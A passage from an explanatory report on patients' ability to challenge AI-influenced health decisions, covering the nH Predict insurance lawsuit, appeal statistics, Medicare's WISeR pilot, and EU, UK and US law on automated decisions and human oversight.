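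They also allege that staff had little freedom to disagree with the tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The complaint, quoted in *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, alleges that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the prediction, even if the patient needs more care. No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

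If they are true, a human reviewer would have had almost no power to correct the tool. One per cent of a 19-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a reviewer who met it could not act on anything nH Predict had missed, however obvious it was to the person at the bedside. If it applied to the reviewer's average, she could give one patient extra days only by giving others fewer.

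UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), it admits that Lokken's medical records show the fractures, that somebody submitted appeals on his behalf, and that it did not cover the care he received after the denial. It has also told the court that the plaintiffs start from the "faulty premise" that nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions.

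In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but he let them proceed with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining dispute is therefore about who or what made the decisions, and the plaintiffs may not have to show that nH Predict's estimates were inaccurate.

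In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected, and whether its developers designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. She did not require UnitedHealth to produce the model's data, rules or source code, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. She deferred the question of whether the tool decides coverage.

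The order also cites a 2024 report by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its software, nH Predict, in 2019. This is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it does not isolate the software's effect. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, naviHealth's staff or policies alone could have raised the denial rate.

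The case is still far from a verdict. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to represent other patients as a class, and set an expected trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second.

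### How often appeals succeed

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's analysis of data that insurers must report to the government. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed ones at least partly. That comes to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, which leaves about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

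Results are even more lopsided for nursing facility admissions. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The review covered June 2024 requests to 19 insurers, whose plans had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that the insurers denied 12% of requests, patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

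naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. This figure often appears alongside the Lokken case, but it is weak evidence about nH Predict. The inspector general counted refusals to admit a patient, whereas nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay, and the published findings do not identify which refusals involved software.

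Appeals succeed less often in some settings. According to a companion report that the American Hospital Association (AHA) summarises, insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. Individual insurers' reversal rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and requires prior authorization for far fewer services, only 28.7% of first appeals succeeded in 2022.

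### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. The "90% error rate" in the Lokken complaint is an overturn rate. Treating it as an error rate assumes that unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones.

The 2023 Medicare Advantage figures show how much depends on that assumption. In that year, as AHA (2025) reported from KFF's earlier analysis, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of denials and insurers reversed 81.7% of those. Out of every 1,000 denials, then, there were 117 appeals, of which about 96 succeeded and 21 failed. Suppose that every reversal marks an error and that every denial the insurer upheld was right. If all 883 unappealed denials were right too, 9.6% of denials were wrong. If all 883 were wrong, 97.9% were. The same calculation gives equally wide ranges for the other figures:

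| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% to 97.9% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |

The first three rows cover all denials, not only those involving AI, so they cannot show how often AI is wrong. The last row is based on the assumptions that the complaint's figures are accurate and that the 0.2% refers to denials.

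The true error rate is unlikely to lie at either end of the range. If unappealed denials in 2023 were wrong half as often as appealed ones, about 46% of all denials were wrong. If they were wrong a tenth as often, the figure was about 17%. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would put the error rate below the overturn rate. But some of the people with the strongest cases are also the sickest, and may be least able to appeal.

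A reversal may not mean the original denial was wrong. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), AHIP, the insurers' trade group, says insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office has sent information that was missing from the original request. Insurers have an interest in blaming paperwork, but KFF mentions the same possibility. Missing information would not easily explain why one insurer in the inspector general's review denied 0.4% of nursing-facility requests and another denied 23%, unless they asked for very different documents.

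A patient's condition may also have changed between the request and the appeal. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal, which would show whether the original decision was bad or the file was incomplete. Some upheld denials must have been wrong too, since patients can lose an appeal by arguing it badly.

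The appeal record also covers only one kind of mistake, wrongful denials. Patients don't appeal approvals, so the record omits treatment that an insurer approved but should have refused.

The paperwork explanation is fairly encouraging for patients. If many denials are overturned once someone supplies a missing document, then the person appealing only had to notice that the insurer lacked a fact, not find a flaw in anyone's reasoning. The woman with the specks could do the same by pointing out that her file omits a benign biopsy.

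### Software that only approves

Insurers and their contractors often say that AI does not deny anyone care. They say the software approves requests that clearly meet the rules and sends the rest to a human reviewer, who makes any decision to deny. Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas for a new Medicare programme, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

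In January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model introduced prior authorization in six states for 13 services in traditional Medicare, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Officials consider these services prone to fraud and waste. Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

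Approval figures from Texas allow a rough test of the routing claim. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that about 62% of requests were approved at first and that this share rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass initially, so they were clearly not treating the first result as final. It is less clear whether they disagreed with that result or had received more documents by then.

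Software that can only approve requests can still affect who is denied care. If it made the first selection in Texas, the 16 of every 100 requests that ended without approval all came from the group it had not approved. Two patients with the same need could get different results because the software approved one and sent the other to a physician who might say no. The physician also knows that the software did not approve the request, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this knowledge could sway the decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that human review protects patients only if reviewers have enough time and the authority to override the AI, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

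WISeR also gives its contractors a financial reason to deny requests. The *WISeR Payment Methodology*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says a company can earn a payment for a request it denies unless the denial is overturned on resubmission or appeal. Low scores for accuracy and speed reduce a company's payments by only 5–10%, according to records that EFF obtained by suing the agency. A company that wrongly denies a request may therefore keep most or all of its payment if the patient's doctor doesn't contest the denial.

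### What happened in WISeR's first year

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared use of the covered services in the six states with use in the rest of the country, before the programme and during its first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level and the other covered services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The comparison with other states makes a nationwide trend an unlikely explanation. But Neprash said that she and Barnett could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and the denials cannot be judged without knowing that.

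Patients and doctors had trouble finding out what the companies had decided, which they needed to know to write a useful appeal. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that the Medicare agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The agency had learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and complained that the Washington company had sent some that were blank or incomplete. Two of the companies replied that the problems were technical or came from a rushed start, and that they had largely fixed them. The warning letters do not show that any patient permanently lost care they needed.

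Formal appeals are also harder to file than in Medicare Advantage. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim. Doctors who want to appeal a denial therefore have to risk treating the patient without being paid. They can instead resubmit the request with better evidence or ask to speak with a reviewer. Some Arizona physicians spent more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange such a conversation.

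These steps also take up patients' time. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had been driving two and a half hours each way every quarter for a spinal injection. This year he made the trip twice for one injection because he learned on arrival that he needed approval. His clinic then wanted him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt, but he has not gone.

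In June 2026, members of Congress asked in a letter for figures on how many WISeR denials doctors have appealed (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme, which is due to run until the end of 2031.

### Why few people appeal, and whether AI can help

Nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials go unchallenged, even though more than 80% of appeals succeed. Some of those patients may have agreed with the denial, or their doctors may have sent a new request or chosen another treatment. But Yaver told Connole that appealing is "taxing on a good day" and that people rarely do it on a good day. Older patients with failing memory may be unable to manage an appeal, and their relatives may be dealing with an insurer for the first time during a family crisis. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action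 over alleged use of AI* reports that the Lokken plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of relying on patients' "impaired conditions, lack of knowledge, and lack of resources" to keep them from appealing.

Appeal and reversal rates also vary by insurer. KFF found that members and doctors appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health and 1.6% at Kaiser. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials, the lowest share of any large insurer.

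Language models can do some of the work. Services such as Claimable and Counterforce Health draft an appeal from the patient's denial letter and medical details, and many people use a general chatbot instead. A high success rate would be poor evidence that such a tool writes good letters, because a service that won 80% of its appeals would only have matched the average for Medicare Advantage.

The tools could help more by getting more people to appeal. If they had doubled the number of Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024, and only half of the additional ones had succeeded, insurers would have reversed about 235,000 more denials. But someone has to read each appeal. DLA Piper recalls that an earlier Medicare audit scheme, which paid auditors a share of what they recovered, led to so many denials that a large backlog of appeals built up. Making appeals easier to write could create another backlog,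 and a long delay would make winning much less useful to patients who need care immediately, such as a nursing-facility bed.

Patients should also check any appeal a model drafts. The AI that misled Joe Riley about his leukaemia misdescribed a real study, and an appeal could contain the same kind of mistake. A patient can confirm the facts about her health and check any quotation from her plan against the document. She will usually need her doctor to check whether a cited study supports her case.

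### Winning without understanding the model

Suppose an insurer stops paying for a woman's nursing-facility stay after 19 days because a model predicts that patients like her are ready to go home by then. She cannot assess the model, and its prediction may be accurate for the average patient. But her therapist can write that she still needs two people to help her stand. Medicare covers skilled care based on the individual patient's needs, within set limits, and Medicare Advantage plans are not allowed to apply stricter criteria than traditional Medicare. Her appeal can succeed without showing any fault in the prediction, because coverage does not depend on how long similar patients stayed.

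People who cannot evaluate a model can therefore win appeals by supplying facts about the patient and pointing to the rule those facts satisfy. The high reversal rates are consistent with this, but without stated reasons for each reversal, nobody can tell how many appeals succeeded this way. The Lokken plaintiffs also rely on a written promise. They are trying to hold UnitedHealth to what its plan documents said about who would make coverage decisions.

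Only part of this carries over to diagnosis. A missing fact can matter just as much there, and the patient may again be the person who knows it. But there is no rule that specks near an old benign biopsy are harmless, so a radiologist has to judge how much the old biopsy counts, and may judge wrongly. A coverage dispute is also settled once the insurer reverses its denial and pays, whereas withdrawing a recommendation for a new biopsy does not change whether the specks are cancer.

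Coverage disputes also involve different interests from disputes over diagnostic AI. An insurer saves money when it refuses to pay, so patients have reason to suspect that its mistakes lean towards denial. The patient usually has an expert on her side, because her own doctor asked for the treatment. No comparable incentive pushes mammography software towards recommending a biopsy, and it can miss cancers as well as raise false alarms. If a woman doubts its flag, her radiologist may be unsure as well, or may be the person she has to persuade.

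Mistaken reversals also do different amounts of harm. An insurer that gives in to a weak appeal usually pays for some care the patient did not need, whereas a radiologist who gives in to a weak objection may leave a cancer untreated. In the override model, a coverage reviewer can therefore do more good than harm while reversing many correct denials, but someone reviewing cancer flags has to be much more selective. An 80% success rate for appeals may be tolerable in insurance even if some of the original denials were right, but the same rate for objections to mammogram flags would be alarming unless nearly all of the withdrawn flags were false alarms.

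## What the law lets clinicians and patients challenge

A Medicare Advantage member can win an appeal without understanding a prediction model, because the law gives her a coverage rule to cite and requires someone to review her case again. A patient who doubts a diagnosis often has no such rule and no right to a review. Her options for challenging it depend on where she lives and, in Europe, on how much a doctor contributed to the decision.

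Suppose software rates a woman's mammogram as normal. A radiologist with a long queue looks at it for 16 seconds, the median for such examinations in the German programme, and agrees, so the woman receives an all-clear. But one of her nipples has recently started to turn inward, which can be a sign of cancer, and nobody asked her about changes. In any country, her quickest remedy is to tell a doctor and ask for more tests. If she wants the hospital to reconsider the reading, or to tell her what part the software played, she needs a legal right.

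### When a doctor's signature removes a right

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An all-clear that delays cancer treatment would almost certainly be significant enough.

In practice, Article 22 of the GDPR is a ban with exceptions, and a hospital must obey it even if no patient complains. An organisation may automate a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with that person makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it. Medical decisions use health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, so a hospital cannot rely on a contract. It needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

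Even then, the patient can ask for a human to intervene, state her view and contest the decision. Guidance from PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, says the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and should consider any new information the person provides. The woman could therefore make a useful challenge by mentioning her nipple, without having to evaluate the image. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or to object generally. If so, the hospital should presumably have to respond to her reasons as well as review the decision.

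The patient has these rights only if the decision was "solely" automated. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) reports that European data protection regulators think human involvement puts a decision outside Article 22 only if that involvement is meaningful. The human must be competent and have the power to change the result. The radiologist meets both requirements on paper, since she can read mammograms and could have rejected the software's rating. Whether 16 seconds of her attention were meaningful is much less clear. Van Kolfschooten expects that such questions will have to be answered case by case.

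A hospital therefore has a legal reason to have a doctor approve every output, even if the doctor adds very little. That approval may take away the patient's right to contest the decision without giving her an independent opinion. Van Kolfschooten points out that the human intervention provided for in Article 22 has to come after the automated decision, because a human who takes part earlier may take the decision outside the article's scope.

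Reading "solely" too broadly could delay the use of software that helps radiologists find more cancers. If every diagnosis that AI influenced counted as automated, hospitals would need explicit consent or a suitable law to use AI in diagnosis. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if a patient who refuses loses her screening appointment, so hospitals would also need to offer readings without AI.

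### A score that decides in practice

The leading case on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score and a broad description of its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets and that lenders made the actual decisions.

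The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court held that when a score plays "a determining role" in this way, calculating it is already an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score to the borrower because the bank made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

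A patient can end up in the same position. A developer may say that doctors make the decisions, as in the licence in the Alabama heart-screening case, while the doctor has no idea why the software rated the scan as it did. If the Court's reasoning extends to medicine, a score could still fall under Article 22 even though a doctor has the formal power to disagree with it. The patient would probably have to bring her challenge to the hospital, because a hospital that runs the software usually controls how her data is used.

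It is harder to say how much reliance is too much. Radiologists in the German programme rejected most of the software's alerts, so the alerts did not determine the outcome. The software's "normal" ratings are harder to assess, because a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that radiologists rely on them. If the software and a radiologist each flag 2% of scans, they must agree on at least 96% of scans, even if the radiologist never sees the software's output. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. A patient would need comparable evidence of how radiologists use the software.

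The most useful evidence would come from cases in which a radiologist's first opinion differed from the software's rating. The software was effectively deciding if the radiologist dropped her own opinion in 95 of 100 such cases, but not if she did so in 30. But a hospital that shows radiologists the rating before they look at the scan has no record of their first opinions. The GDPR requires the hospital to be able to show that it complies, so the woman could at least ask what evidence it has that its radiologists' involvement is meaningful.

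SCHUFA was mainly about whether a score could be a "decision", and the Court had no doctor's judgement to assess. Van Kolfschooten thinks the ruling makes a broad reading of Article 22 more likely in medicine but does not settle what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The case also took more than five years, from the borrower's complaint to the regulator in October 2018 to the Court's ruling in December 2023. A patient with an untreated tumour cannot wait that long to learn whether she was entitled to a review.

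### What the patient must be able to learn

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with explanations in another credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of how the system used her data to reach the result. The main purpose of this right is to let her contest the decision. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company also cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complex to explain.

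The Court said that a what-if explanation may be enough if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. This could work well for a cancer risk score based on age, breast density and medical history. A hospital might tell a woman that her estimated risk would have been 2% instead of 5% if her file had included an earlier benign biopsy. She could then ask the hospital to add the missing record.

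What-if explanations work less well for software that reads images, because its data are pixels. A woman cannot do much with the knowledge that a brighter patch in the image would have changed her rating. These explanations also describe only how the software behaves. If it would have rated her risk lower because of the biopsy, somebody with medical knowledge still has to judge whether that is correct. Even a simple explanation will be too difficult for some patients. Healthcare in Europe's *Do patients have a right to understand health AI?* gives estimates that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens find health information hard to understand.

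Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets prevented it from saying more. The Court ruled that an Austrian law generally excluding access to trade secrets was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This helps patients because a regulator can appoint an expert to examine what the patient could not understand herself.

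The ruling also separates the right to an explanation from the ordinary right to see one's data and check that they are correct. That right applies whether or not a decision was solely automated, so a doctor's signature cannot remove it. The woman with the missing biopsy record can ask for her file and have the hospital correct it, which requires her to know her own history but not radiology. Dun & Bradstreet also treated a credit profile as personal data that its subject may obtain, which suggests that a patient could obtain the software's rating of her scan too.

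### The AI Act

The EU also has an AI Act, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need independent safety checks, including many medical devices, and AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and certain public services. Mammography software is in the first group.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

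Those duties require more than a signature, but they depend heavily on what the overseer can do. A radiologist who is aware of automation bias may still follow wrong advice, as many of the physicians in Pakistan did after 20 hours of training. Article 26 also does not mention time, although "support" could reasonably include enough time to read a scan properly.

None of this applies to the woman's mammogram yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

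Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a developer sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy mammography software in 2029 that does not have to comply with Article 14. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

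The European Union also allowed the Commission, its executive body, to limit certain duties where product law already gives equal protection. For medical devices, it can limit duties including those in Article 14, but not those in Article 26. Hospitals will therefore still have to choose competent overseers, even if developers can follow medical device rules instead of Article 14.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain the role it played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so a doctor's approval would not remove it.

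But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. That list includes the triage of emergency patients, public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health services, and the pricing of health insurance. It does not include reading mammograms, so Article 86 does not give patients the right to ask why imaging software reached a conclusion, though *Healthcare in Europe* suggests they are increasingly entitled to ask. Van Kolfschooten writes that Article 86 explicitly excludes AI medical devices. Most are excluded because Annex III does not list their uses, but Article 86 does not mention devices. A medical device that triages emergency patients would seem to be covered.

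European patients' rights under Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to any medical software, but may no longer apply once a doctor approves the output. Their right under Article 86 of the EU AI Act still applies after that approval, but it does not cover most medical software.

Developers may also be able to remove a listed system from the high-risk group by arguing that it only performs a preparatory task. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that patients and others would then lose the explanation as well.

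It is unclear when Article 86 became usable. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Omnibus kept the original dates for provisions it did not amend, which include Article 86, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a hospital might argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. Article 86 also entitles a patient only to an explanation, not to a new decision.

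### The American test: can a clinician review the basis?

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a law passed in 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The software must meet all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
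- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Mammography software analyses images, so it remains a device however well it explains its results. The FDA issued new guidance on these conditions in January 2026, listed on its site as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the full text, reproduced in the consultancy Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis can avoid regulation, but software that produces those findings from the image cannot.

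The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by naming the patients the software is for and the data it needs, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data. A clinician with this information could check several of Lange's conditions for withholding deference, including whether her patient is outside the system's validated domain. The information would help her less if the system had the right data but reasoned badly from them.

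The FDA thinks nobody can properly review a recommendation in an emergency, because there is too little time and automation bias gets worse. Software for urgent decisions therefore cannot be exempt from device regulation. The fictional PE-TER would be a regulated device, since it recommends treatment for a patient whose blood clot may need immediate attention. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not said exactly when a decision is time-critical.

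By the same logic, a 16-second reading leaves too little time for review, but the FDA considers the urgency of the task rather than the doctor's workload. A tool for a routine decision can therefore qualify for the exemption even if the hospital gives doctors only a few seconds to use it.

In its January guidance, the FDA relaxed another part of the test. Exempt software could previously offer only a list of treatment recommendations, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

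Neither the GPT-4 experiment with radiologists nor the sepsis experiment supports the worry that a single answer discourages independent thought. The condition that only one option is appropriate may be a greater danger, because software that has wrongly excluded the right diagnosis will appear to meet it.

The test also depends on what developers intend and provide, not on how often clinicians catch mistakes. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether people can use the information. A developer could supply a clear account of its validation study that busy doctors never open. This matters most for exempt software, because the FDA does not check it before sale and the clinician may be the only person able to notice an error.

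Patients cannot take the clinician's place in this test. The FDA guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. It refers developers to older policies, some of which leave low-risk products alone. Covington criticises the 2026 guidance for focusing on tools for professionals.

Whether or not software is exempt, the FDA's rules give patients and doctors no right to have a recommendation reconsidered. Either can report a suspected malfunction, and the FDA can act against an unsafe product, but it will not reread a patient's mammogram.

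### Health records and insurance

Since January 2025, US federal certification rules for electronic health records have required developers that supply predictive tools with their products to give users 31 items of information about each tool, including its intended use, known limits, input data, and performance in outside tests. A doctor could learn from this information that nobody had tested a tool on patients like hers.

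The rule does not require anyone to give this information to patients, and much of it would mean little to them. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation, arguing that they burdened developers without enough benefit. That argument has some merit if few clinicians read the information, but hospitals choosing software and experts investigating a mistake may also need it.

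HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives patients a more direct right to obtain their records and ask a provider to amend anything inaccurate or incomplete. The provider can refuse if it thinks the record is accurate and complete, but must let the patient add a statement of disagreement. Like the European right to correct data, this could help the woman with the missing biopsy record. But HIPAA does not require a radiologist to reread her scan after the record is corrected.

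The law is much more specific about insurance. Suppose the woman's doctor examines her and requests an MRI, and her insurer refuses to pay because a model rates her risk as low. If she has a Medicare Advantage plan, federal rules require the insurer to consider her own medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes when it decides whether care is necessary. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any denial made on medical grounds.

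Medicare officials said in February 2024 that an insurer may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but not one that relies on a large set of other patients' data instead of the individual patient's circumstances. For example, an insurer cannot end payment for a nursing facility based only on a predicted length of stay. In 2025 the officials declined to adopt a further proposed rule on insurers' use of AI, but insurers still had to assess each patient individually.

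Under this rule, the woman can argue that the insurer ignored something about her, such as the change in her nipple. But she may not know what the reviewer considered. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case are trying to establish that in court.

California has gone further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025, which bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues may make that decision. A tool that insurers use in the process must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and must not rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the tool.

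A California patient whose insurer rejects her complaint can ask for an independent medical review, in which outside doctors examine whether the care is necessary. But SB 1120 does not cover everyone in the state, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage, and many large employers pay for their staff's care directly through plans that are exempt from state insurance law.

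SB 1120 only partly solves the problem of hurried reviewers. It requires the professional to be competent and prohibits the AI from replacing her judgement, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing a case. If she approves nearly all of the software's recommendations, a regulator will have to work out whether she agrees with them or has stopped checking. European courts face the same difficulty with Article 22.

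### Britain's 2025 reform

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. They make it easier for organisations to automate many decisions, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

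Health care gets much less of this freedom because the Act keeps strict limits on significant automated decisions that use health data. Broadly, a hospital still needs the patient's explicit consent for such a decision, or a legal basis that involves a substantial public interest.

The reform clarifies that a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data. The woman could argue that a radiologist who glanced at her scan and accepted the software's rating was not meaningfully involved. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a scan, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

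### One hurried reading under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to the all-clear that the radiologist approved after 16 seconds. The coverage row is based on the assumption that the woman's doctor has since asked for an MRI scan and her insurer has refused to pay.

| Law | What she can challenge | Before whom | What she needs to know or show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The all-clear, if the radiologist's involvement was not meaningful | The hospital, then the data protection regulator or a court | How much the radiologist relied on the software |
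| GDPR, access and correction | Wrong or missing data | The same | Her own medical history |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing yet; from August 2028, possible breaches by newer systems | The authority that supervises AI products | That the system does not allow proper oversight |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing, because mammography is not a listed use | Nobody | Not applicable |
| US device rules | The safety of the software, but not her diagnosis | The FDA | That the software may have malfunctioned |
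| US privacy law | Wrong or missing records | The hospital or clinic | Her own medical history |
| US coverage rules | The refusal to pay for the MRI scan | The insurer, then an outside reviewer | Why she needs the scan |
| UK data protection law | The all-clear, if human involvement was not meaningful | The hospital, then the regulator or a court | How much the radiologist relied on the software |

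The radiologist can change her own reading without any of these procedures. In every country here, she can look again, disagree with the software and recommend more tests, but she has no legal right to the time this takes. If her hospital expects her to read scans too quickly, she can complain to her managers or professional body, but she has no claim under Article 22, which protects patients.

The woman's strongest rights concern facts she already knows. She can correct her history or explain why she needs a scan without understanding the software. To use Article 22, however, she has to find out what the radiologist did during 16 seconds that she did not witness. The hospital may have a record of when the radiologist opened and closed the image, but probably not of what the radiologist thought.

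In Europe, a patient who gets an all-clear from AI has a stronger legal position if no radiologist looked at her scan. The hospital then needs her explicit consent or a law that allows it to rely on the AI alone, and she can ask for a human reading and contest the all-clear. If a radiologist looked at the image, even for 16 seconds, the hospital can argue that she has already had a human reading and has no right to another.

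## What clinical AI must provide for a challenge to work

A patient with a legal right to contest an all-clear still needs grounds for contesting it. In 2020, Ploug and Holm set out what she would need to know. Many guidelines demand that medical AI be explainable but disagree about what that means, so Ploug and Holm proposed a practical standard that an explanation is good enough if the patient can use it to contest the diagnosis effectively.

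### Four grounds and thirteen questions

On their account, a patient may contest the use of her data, possible bias, the system's diagnostic performance, and how the hospital divides work between AI and staff. They base these rights on her interests in privacy, freedom from discrimination, and protecting herself from harm. To exercise these rights, she needs answers to thirteen questions.

| Ground | What the patient needs to know |
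|---|---|
| Use of data | 1. What types of personal data did the system use?<br>2. Where did the data come from? |
| Bias | 3. What data did the developers train it on?<br>4. Who labelled those data?<br>5. What biases did anyone test for? |
| Diagnostic performance | 6. How well does the system perform?<br>7. How did testers measure that?<br>8. Which inputs mattered most for this diagnosis?<br>9. What are the alternatives, and how probable are they?<br>10. What would lead to a reconsideration? |
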